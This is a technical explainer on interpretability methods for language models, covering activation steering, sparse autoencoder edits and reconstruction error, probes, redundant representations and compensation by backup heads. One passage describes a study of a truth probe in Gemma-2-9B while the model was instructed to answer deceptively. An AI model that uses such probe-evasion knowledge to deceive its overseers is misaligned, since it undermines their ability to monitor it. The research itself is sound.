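In that network, activations have four numbers. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive, so it is inactive on all four natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first member of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's result to 0.5. This alone makes the network choose class A. The edit was exactly the average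 natural difference, yet it produced the expected answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a more general result. A model can receive only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space. Under fairly mild assumptions, adding a vector calculated from the difference between two average activations almost surely produces a state that matches none of these points, so no prompt can reproduce it exactly.

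The theorem concerns exact matches between edited and natural activations, so it doesn't show that the edited state is abnormal in any way that matters. Even a shift far too small to affect the output would fail to match any natural activation exactly. Mishra and colleagues don't determine how close edited activations come to natural ones.

It can be reasonable to tolerate some departure from natural activations. Editing one property while holding everything else fixed often creates a combination that no text would produce, but the purpose of the experiment is to separate that property from the others. Grant and colleagues argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. If the unusual part of an activation doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output.

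Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often edits succeed by unnatural means. After each successful edit, they restricted later neurons to the range of values seen in natural runs with the same output, and checked whether the decision survived. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent in one subject–verb agreement test. The search for effective edits in that test excluded the directions in which natural activations vary most, so it was more likely than usual to find unnatural edits. The method can also miss cases where each neuron stays within its range but the combination is abnormal.

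Rejecting edits that land too far from natural activations would be a poor solution. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in models so they would know which edits succeeded through them, then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those edits. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing. The misleading edits, which used the hidden pathways, were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

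An edit that produces a null result could have an unnatural side effect that cancels the intended effect or appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their small network so that the same edit produced the expected class in one context and a different class in another. They recommend reporting how far edited activations depart from natural ones and testing each edit in several contexts. In the invented example, the researchers could repeat the 6-unit edit on sentences with singular distractors, or with a longer phrase between the subject and the verb.

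## Edits made through a sparse autoencoder

For the edits described so far, researchers first had to find a direction using a probe or pairs of prompts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that provides thousands of candidate directions at once. It learns to approximate the model's activations at one site, each as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed collection. If one of those directions seems to stand for plural subjects, researchers can try to edit grammatical number by changing how much of it the activation contains. However, the approximation is never exact, and the error may contain part of the property they want to edit.

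### From activation to features and back

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of an SAE as

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one *feature*, and a feature *fires* when its strength is above zero. The function σ makes the list sparse. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

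The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get the *reconstruction*, ĥ. The difference ε = h − ĥ is the *reconstruction error*.

Every feature has an encoder vector w, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training doesn't force the two to point in the same direction. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it fires, but training only rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, so a feature need not correspond to a single concept.

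### Measuring fidelity

The most common measure of an SAE's accuracy is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which compares the squared error with how much the activations vary around their mean:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean‖²

An FVU of 0.1 means that the SAE explains 90 percent of the variance. This can be very misleading if most of the variance lies along one direction, which is common in language models. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions, known as *massive activations*. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. If a share s of the variance lies there and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

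FVU outside that direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − s)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Grammatical number is probably in that unexplained 33 percent, which is easy to miss when only the total is reported.

FVU also doesn't show whether the model needs the missing part. To find out, researchers replace h with ĥ while the model is running and measure its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. They often report the *loss recovered*:

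loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the SAE) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0, setting the whole activation to zero raises it to 12.0, and using the reconstruction gives 3.3. The loss recovered is 8.7/9.0, or 97 percent. Yet the SAE has done substantial damage, because raising the loss by 0.3 multiplies perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, by e^0.3 = 1.35. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activation is so destructive. If replacing the activation with its average raised the loss only to 6.0, the same SAE would score 90 percent against that baseline. It is better to report the increase in loss itself, as Delisle and Tan do.

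Loss depends only on the token that came next, so an SAE can raise that token's probability in some places, lower it in others, and leave the average unchanged. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q) the replacement:

KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

It is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. But an average over ordinary text can still hide damage to the behaviour under study. Suppose the reconstruction ruins subject–verb agreement, raising the loss by 2.0 at the one token in a hundred where a verb must agree with a distant subject. The average loss then rises by only 0.02, and the loss recovered, measured from the same 12.0, is 99.8 percent.

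### Two ways to edit a feature

Suppose researchers change the feature strengths from z to z′. They can pass the decoder's output straight to the model, which is *plain decoding*:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec

They can also add the original reconstruction error back, which makes an *error-preserving edit*:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + ε

Since ε = h − W_dec z − b_dec, the second formula simplifies to

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

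To ablate a single feature with strength z_i and direction d_i, researchers subtract z_i d_i from the original activation. Setting the feature to zero and replacing the activation with the autoencoder's decoded output also subtracts the reconstruction error ε. This second edit is unintended and may be larger than the first.

The error-preserving edit avoids that damage, but it keeps any part of the concept that the error contains. Suppose a concept has strength 6 in the original activation, with 4 captured by one feature and the other 2 in the error.

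| What the model receives | Strength of the concept | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 6 | Present |
| Reconstruction, no feature changed | 4 | Removed |
| Feature set to zero, plain decoding | 0 | Removed |
| Feature set to zero, error-preserving edit | 2 | Present |

The error-preserving edit leaves a third of the concept. If a later component responds the same way to any strength above 1, the output won't change, even though the feature is now zero. The researchers could set the feature to −2 to cancel the remainder, but the encoder never produces negative strengths, and they would have to know how much of the concept was in the error.

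Plain decoding removes the whole concept here, along with everything else in the reconstruction error. If the output changes, researchers can't tell which removal caused it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the ablated reconstruction with the unablated one instead of with the original activation, so their two runs differ only in the feature. This is the right comparison for plain decoding, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that has already lost the error. If the reconstruction alone ruins the behaviour, the feature edit may have nothing left to change.

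### The two edits compared on an image generator

Developers sometimes alter text-to-image models so that they no longer draw a particular thing. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit in a model altered to stop it drawing cats. They added cat-related features to its activations, with strengths taken from the original model, and counted how often a detector found a cat in the images.

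They tested whether SAE quality mattered by varying how long they trained the SAE that contained most of the relevant features.

| Variance explained by that SAE | Reconstruction only | Features added, plain decoding | Features added, error preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 20% | 36% | 77% |
| 58% | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 66% | 16% | 84% | 88% |
| 74% | 21% | 95% | 82% |
| 78% | 34% | 70% | 89% |

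With plain decoding, the success rate rose by about 15 percentage points for every 10 points of variance explained, although it fell with the best SAE. The error-preserving edit showed no clear trend, with a slope of 0.30 and a confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.66, which is too wide to establish that the SAE's quality had no effect. The difference between the two slopes was much clearer (1.21, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.60). Someone who used the worst SAE with plain decoding would have greatly underestimated the features' effectiveness.

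Reconstructing the activations without changing any feature also brought cats back in 16 to 34 percent of images. Shi and colleagues had trained the SAEs only on the original model's activations, so perhaps the reconstruction pulled the altered model's activations back towards those. Anyone who compared plain decoding with the altered model would have wrongly attributed these cats to the added features.

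This test covered one concept and one method of erasing it. It also added a concept, whereas many experiments remove one. Removal can leave a copy of the concept in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, where researchers may miss it. Adding a concept doesn't carry this risk, so the result doesn't show that error-preserving edits are also better for removal.

### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues found that the part of activations that SAEs fail to explain, which they call "dark matter", has a lot of structure. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the original activation typically explained about half of the variation in the error vector, and between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in its size. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. If grammatical number lies partly in one of these groups, that part will be in the error,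 and an edit that preserves the error will leave it unchanged.

A larger SAE helps only up to a point. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed about the same size as SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

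A concept can end up in the error simply through *shrinkage*. Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of their features, which makes them understate every strength. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a tiny artificial network. When the active features were allowed to take their best strengths, those strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average. At that rate, a concept of strength 6 would read as 4.9, and the remaining 1.1 would go into the error. A TopK SAE, which lacks this penalty, showed almost no shrinkage. Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage was not the main reason they could predict errors.

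Researchers have disagreed about how harmful a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee called these errors pathological, reporting that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed a model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random move mostly changes the activation in ways the model is insensitive to.

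Earlier work had judged the autoencoder's errors against a comparison that moved each activation towards another one. This partly deletes the original activation, which is unusually disruptive. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead moved it along the difference between two unrelated activations. The errors no longer looked abnormal against this fairer comparison. In the sixth layer, they changed the output about as much as the comparison did, though the match was worse in some other layers.

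This makes the error less mysterious, but it doesn't make plain decoding safe, because a large error can still be very disruptive even if a realistic change of the same size would be just as disruptive.

The errors were still large in 2026. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Massive activations caused part of this error, because on the affected tokens some SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active features to reproduce the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the remaining error fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested.

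### When a feature captures only part of a concept

Larger SAEs often split a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. A small SAE might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate features for plural tools, plural animals and so on. If several of these fire on "keys", ablating one removes only part of the plural information. Researchers who get a null result from editing one feature should therefore try editing the whole group.

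*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for plural nouns and another for the word "scissors". Since "scissors" is always plural, the "scissors" feature's direction can include the plural, and the plural feature can stay inactive on that word. Training favours this because it uses one active feature instead of two. The plural feature may look reliable on most nouns, but ablating it on "scissors" does nothing because its strength there is already zero. Chanin and colleagues identified absorption in SAEs for large language models in 2024. According to Bal, they found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it.

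A concept may also be spread too widely for a few features to capture. Shi and colleagues had little success restoring the painting styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner with SAE features. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the style, which doesn't use an SAE, did bring back the brushwork. So the failures with SAE features didn't show that the altered models couldn't respond to those styles.

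### Features that don't fire, and signs that are wrong

Researchers sometimes look for a concept's feature by picking the one whose decoder direction is most similar to a known direction for the concept. This can select a feature that matches the known direction almost perfectly but never activates when the concept is present.

Bal showed this by comparing a good SAE with a deliberately poor one in the artificial network, where the true directions of 22 concepts were known. In the first run, for 17 of the 22 concepts, the poor SAE's best-matching feature never fired. The abstract describes these 17 as 77 percent of features that passed a standard similarity test, but only one of them had passed it. In a more carefully controlled rerun, which gives a better estimate, three of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE never fired, and neither did two of the 22 in the good SAE. Those last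 two matched their concepts' directions almost exactly, with cosine similarities above 0.999.

The network had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had learned one feature for each axis. Since feature strengths can't be negative, each of these features fires for one concept and never for its opposite. Models could easily store singular and plural this way. Ablating a "plural" feature on the singular noun "key" would then subtract nothing, however well its direction matched the number axis, because the feature is already at zero there.

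Adding a feature can have an effect even when ablating it doesn't. Bal forced one of the silent features to a negative strength, and this moved the intended concept 310 times as much as it moved the other concepts on average.

The sign of the edit matters, though. Bal's first version of this test always pushed features in the positive direction. In one small test model, the matching direction pointed the opposite way, so the push drove the output below zero. The model's last step replaces negative values with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. When the outcome is continuous, an effect of exactly zero is worth investigating, because even an irrelevant edit usually changes the last few decimal places.

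In GPT-2, Bal looked for features matching 83 concepts. Only seven passed even a much lower similarity threshold, and one of those seven never fired, so the rate in real language models is still very uncertain. But researchers can easily check whether a feature fires on the prompts they are studying by running the encoder once on each prompt.

### Choosing the wrong features

A feature may fire reliably with a concept and still have little influence on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 features associated with the answer in this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with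 an edit only a quarter as large. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, but their wider results agree with it. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 percent for predictions from correlations.

Choosing features by the damage they cause when ablated has a different problem. Because of massive activations, many of the features that cause the most damage help reconstruct the dominant direction. Each of them also points partly in other directions, and those parts cancel when all the features are present. Ablating one feature breaks the cancellation, which harms the model regardless of what that feature appears to represent.

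Delisle and Tan showed how this can produce a null result on subject–verb agreement. They chose five features from the 50 most damaging and replaced their strengths with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a control patch, taken from a sentence in which only another noun had changed, did not. No edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction and chose from the next 50, the success rates rose to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent. Both sets of edits used the same SAEs, so the initial null results came from the choice of features.

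Results can also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image model and paired their most similar features. Li ablated each feature in a pair on its own and compared the changes in the model's output. The second ablation closely reproduced the first for 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs in three settings. When Li shuffled the pairs, none matched. Replacing one feature with a combination of features from the other SAE barely improved these rates, so feature splitting was probably not the main cause of the mismatches. A null result for a feature in one SAE may therefore not hold for the most similar feature in another, and researchers can check this by repeating the edit with a second SAE.

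A feature that affects the output may push it in different directions on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues ablated features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the logits. Effects were especially variable for features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, because the word to copy differs between prompts. Such changes can cancel out when averaged, so reporting their average absolute size as well keeps the effect visible.

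### SAE features as a manipulation check

Researchers who edit activations without an SAE might still use one to check the result. After adding a plural direction, for example, they could run the encoder and see whether the "plural" feature became stronger. If it didn't, they might conclude that the manipulation had failed.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) gives a reason to distrust this conclusion. Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, into SAE features. The concept's own feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, which was not detectably better than chance. The vectors that changed behaviour most were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Some other vectors seemed to match the SAE better, but mostly through features for formatting and syntax.

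If an edit can change behaviour as intended without involving the concept's feature, an unchanged feature is weak evidence of a failed manipulation. The feature could stay unchanged because the vectors bypass the model's normal representation of the concept, or because the SAE split the concept across several features, absorbed it into other features or left it in the reconstruction error. Before using a feature as a check, researchers should at least confirm that it responds when the property changes in the text, for example from "key" to "keys". If they made the edit by changing that feature, the change in the feature is no evidence that the manipulation worked.

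A probe is a more independent check, but its reading can shift even when an edit misses what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ablated features with error-preserving edits. Ablating features that aligned with the probe, but were not among those the model's answer was most sensitive to, shifted the probe's reading by 24 percent and reversed only 6 percent of answers. Ablating features that met both criteria shifted the reading by 5 percent but reversed up to 27 percent of answers. The second group was bound to have an advantage in reversing answers, because it was chosen partly for its influence on them. Still, if they had ablated only the first group, the result would have looked like a successful edit with little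 effect on behaviour.

### Diagnostics for a null result

After a null result from an SAE edit, researchers can run four checks, beginning with the SAE itself and ending with the model's behaviour.

Researchers should first measure the autoencoder's fidelity on the experiment's prompts, at the edited position. A published figure for ordinary text is not enough. They need the FVU with any dominant direction excluded, and the KL divergence at the token where the model makes its choice. Tiwari and colleagues did part of this for their truth experiment and reported a normalized squared error of 0.21, so the reconstruction missed about a fifth of the signal. Researchers should also confirm at this stage that the chosen features fire on these prompts.

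The next step is to find out where the concept is. A linear probe with weights p splits exactly between the two parts of the activation:

p·h = p·ĥ + p·ε

Researchers can calculate both terms for the singular and plural versions of each prompt. If a third of the difference between the versions comes from ε, even an error-preserving edit that corrects every feature will leave that third in place. They should also train a new probe on the errors alone, because the errors may encode grammatical number along directions that the original probe ignores. If the new probe can predict number from them, the edit left behind information that the model might be using.

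Researchers should then run the encoder again on the edited activation. It may seem obvious that an ablated feature will now read zero, but that isn't guaranteed. Ablating a firing feature subtracts z_i d_i from the activation, and the encoder responds along w_i, so its new value before any sparsity rule is

z_i(1 − w_i·d_i)

If w_i·d_i is 0.7, a feature that had strength 4 still has strength 1.2 when the edited activation is re-encoded. Other features for the same concept may also appear. In a TopK SAE, another feature usually becomes active when one drops out, so a new feature matters only if it relates to the concept. This check follows from the encoder's formula and covers only information that the SAE can represent, so it can't replace the probe.

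Researchers should also run the model on the reconstruction without changing any feature, and measure the same outcome. Suppose the original model's logit difference is +4.0 and the reconstruction alone raises it to +5.5. If the plural edit, decoded without adding the reconstruction error back, then gives +4.0, a comparison with the original model shows no effect, even though the edit lowered the outcome by 1.5. If the reconstruction alone and the edited version both give +2.5, the whole drop from +4.0 came from leaving out the error.

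This run is also useful for error-preserving edits. If the outcome collapses when the error is missing, the model depends on something that the feature edit left untouched. With the error added back and no feature changed, the activation and the outcome should both match the originals, apart from rounding. If either differs by more than that, the code has a bug.

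## Other copies of the information and later compensation

In the invented example, the researchers made the full-size edit at "cabinets", the last token, where the model predicts the verb. The edit switched the subject's number almost completely, with a completeness of 0.95, but lowered the outcome by only 0.05 logits. The model may still use the number stored at that token. The outcome may have barely changed because the model holds the same information somewhere else, or because later layers make up for the change.

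### Copies at other tokens and layers

To choose a verb, the model has to move the subject's number from the noun to the last token, and for several layers both positions may carry it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) traced a similar move in three language models, which had to complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Patching in a single activation from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor" worked at the subject's position in early layers and at the final token in late ones. Testing only one of these positions would therefore give null results in some layers.

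The information can also be spread over many positions. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version to find where the two differed. Below layer 12, exchanging activations at every position at once had the clearest effect. From layer 14 onward, exchanging them at the positions of the text the model was reading had no effect, because the positions after it now carried the difference. The study tested 12 layers because a test at only two can miss a contribution confined to the others.

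Near the output, patching one position may be enough to largely restore the original output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the position where a small model, Mamba-130M, gives its answer, with only one block of computation left. This recovered about 98 percent of the original logit gap on two tasks, although every other position still held activations from the wrong input.

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching one layer at a time in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B revealed no layer that reliably restored the correct answer. The processing might be spread over many components, or it might happen in one place that the method missed. The paper rightly leaves both possibilities open, noting that distinguishing them would take further experiments, including patching several consecutive layers together.

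### Copies within one activation

The same activation can also contain two copies of the information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation that contains a sentence's grammatical structure twice. The model's later layers use the first copy, but a probe learns to read the second. If researchers use the probe to build an edit, they change only the second copy. The probe's output then changes while the model's stays the same, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammar.

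They found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They split each 768-number activation in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole activation contained 2.7. Without any overlap, the whole would have contained at least 4.8.

Their remedy was the *dropout probe*. During training, the researchers hide a random share of the numbers in each activation, choosing different numbers for each batch. A probe that relied on one copy would fail whenever that copy was hidden, so training pushes it to use them all. The researchers then stop hiding numbers and adjust the activation step by step until the probe predicts a different grammatical structure, which changes every copy because the probe uses them all.

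Tucker and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall". An edit towards one reading should raise the probability of "was", and an edit towards the other should raise that of "were". In the original BERT, ordinary probes of the distance between words in the syntax tree produced this effect, but ordinary probes of depth produced little or none. Probes trained with 40 percent of their inputs hidden produced much larger effects.

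An earlier study had found that a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions did not use grammatical structure. In this model, ordinary depth probes gave noisy results and ordinary distance probes gave small effects, while dropout probes gave larger and steadier effects. Depth probes showed this improvement on all three sets of questions and at every dropout rate above zero. The dropout probes were worse at parsing sentences, so greater accuracy can't explain their advantage.

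Tucker and colleagues compared edits that satisfied their probes equally well, but the edits may have differed in size. Dropout probes may have produced larger changes to the activations, which could explain some of their advantage. But damage alone is unlikely to push answers towards the intended reading. Editing activations towards the correct structure also improved the model's answers to difficult questions.

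In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percent, even with dropout probes. This makes a redundant copy a less likely explanation for those null results. However, both models answered "follows" to every test prompt, so the probabilities may have been stuck near their maximum.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

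Researchers discovered compensation when they removed parts of a model that they had good reason to think were important. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and called them name movers. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5 percent, because eight other heads, the *backup name movers*, had taken over the copying.

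They guessed that the cause was dropout in GPT-2's training, which switches off random parts of the network and so trains it to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated its attention layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

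These studies compare two measures of importance. The *total effect* of an edit is the change in the output when every later component is free to respond. The *direct effect* is the change when researchers hold all the later components at their unedited outputs, so that the edit reaches the logits only through the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example. A head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2:

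compensation = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Rushing and Nanda call this *self-repair*. They ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found that self-repair was common but incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on another.

Compensation usually leaves some effect behind. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. In the invented example, the edit produced less than 1 percent of the effect of swapping the noun. Compensation would have to be unusually complete to explain that alone.

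### Compensation from normalization layers

Some apparent self-repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the final activation by a scale factor, S, that is roughly proportional to its norm. Ablating a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for the case where nothing else responds:

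change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.03. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.515, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. A 3 percent change in scale can therefore produce nearly all the compensation in their example, even though no later component behaves differently.

By one rough estimate, normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The kind of ablation matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, replacing its output with its output on other text lowered the normalization scale factor in 91 percent of cases, while setting the output to zero lowered it in every case.

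Later work found a smaller role for normalization. When Gong and colleagues held the scale factors at their original values, the backup name movers kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined to normalization. They replaced the values of one or two neurons with values from matching prompts, which doesn't necessarily shrink the activation the way removing a whole head does.

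Normalization is also a poor explanation for the invented null result. The 6-unit edit barely changes the activation's norm. The final scale factor multiplies the whole logit difference by a positive number, so it can't turn a preference for "are" back into a preference for "is".

### Does compensation switch on or was it there already?

The name "backup" suggests a component that waits until another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many compensating components are active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and changed a few neurons that carry much of the answer. They expressed the strength of the neurons' signal as λ, which is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component r to the original answer then follows a straight line:

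contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. Using made-up values of 0.5 for "own" and −1 for γ, the component opposes the answer by 0.5 in the unedited model, supports it by 0.5 when the signal is removed and supports it by 1.5 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it appears to compensate for the edit.

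Of 81 later directions that the edit could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the change and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths reasonably well. The evidence comes from one task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant, but their measurements only partly support this. The backups already contributed +0.57 before the removal and +1.68 after it, and their contribution rose gradually as more name movers were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

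If compensation is proportional to the change, researchers can't avoid it by making a moderately larger edit, because the compensation grows too. The dose-response curve will be shallow, and flat only if the cancellation is exact.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without an edit. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and often wrote something similar itself when they removed it. They suggest that this could be why steering often needs very large edits, but they didn't test that. If it is, an edit could pass a manipulation check at its own site and be partly gone one layer later.

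### Reading the property again at later layers

Researchers can start by following the edited property through the network. They train a validation probe for each later layer and apply it during the edited run. In the invented example, the probes give "plural" a probability of 0.95 immediately after the edit but only 0.10 four layers later, so the edit did not last.

The probes also show where the original number came from. At "key", the noun's own position, the activation still encodes "singular" because the researchers never edited it. Attention copies the number from "key" to "cabinets" again in the layers after the edit.

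This test needs many probes but little computing. Tucker and colleagues trained each of theirs in about two minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, training 60 probes, one for each of five tokens in each of 12 layers, would take two hours. The test's main weakness is that when a property returns after an edit, it can't show whether attention copied the property from another token or later layers rebuilt it.

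If the probe instead still read "plural" in every later layer and the verb didn't change, the original number would be less likely to have returned to "cabinets". The model might still take that number directly from "key" in one of the last layers.

### Editing several sites together

The next step is to edit the suspected copies at the same time. When the researchers switch the number at both "key" and "cabinets", the outcome falls by 5.2 logits, from +4.0 to −1.2, and the model prefers "are". That drop is 65 percent of the effect of swapping the noun in the text. The model clearly depends on the subject's number, and the earlier null result was possible because one copy remained unedited.

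The missing 2.8 logits could be due to copies at other tokens, differences between singular and plural activations that the edit direction doesn't cover, or compensation. The researchers should also edit "key" alone. If that lowers the outcome just as much, the copy at "cabinets" was unnecessary at this layer. If it has little effect, either copy is enough for the model, and only editing both together can show that the model depends on them.

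The effects of separate edits therefore can't simply be added up. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Five tokens in a 12-layer model give 60 sites and 1,770 pairs of sites, not counting larger groups. Even a careful search can miss some combinations. Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26-head circuit they identified in GPT-2 small was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Random removals suggested that it was complete, but a search designed to find failures found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

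Edits also become less informative as they get wider. Suppose the researchers replace the activations at every position in one layer with those from "The keys to the cabinets". The outcome must then fall by the full 8.0, because the remaining layers compute exactly what they would for the plural sentence. The fall doesn't show where in the sentence the model stores the number.

Other wide edits do damage that researchers could mistake for the intended effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, patched activations at the answer position and got consistent shifts in both directions. Patching all positions also moved the output, but sometimes the wrong way. Tucker and colleagues found that their strongest edits with the highest dropout rates made answers worse, possibly because the activations no longer resembled natural ones.

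One precaution is to measure how the same edit changes predictions on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues did this after removing the name movers along with eight other heads, which they chose in several ways. Removing the known backups changed next-token predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for heads chosen only because they had large effects once the name movers were gone. Removing the second set would have been a misleading test of redundancy, because it disrupts much more than the copying of names.

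### Holding later components at their unedited values

To test for compensation, researchers run the model normally and save the outputs of the later components they suspect. They then repeat the edit while holding those components to their saved outputs. If the edit now has an effect, the components had been compensating.

After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. They also held eight heads selected by their own method, which lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads (with a wide margin of error).

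Their method looks for heads whose removal matters more after the name movers are removed. Given a random known backup and a random other head, it ranked the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Researchers can use their method without a list of suspected backups, but they need to know which primary components to remove first. It requires two extra runs per candidate on each batch of prompts.

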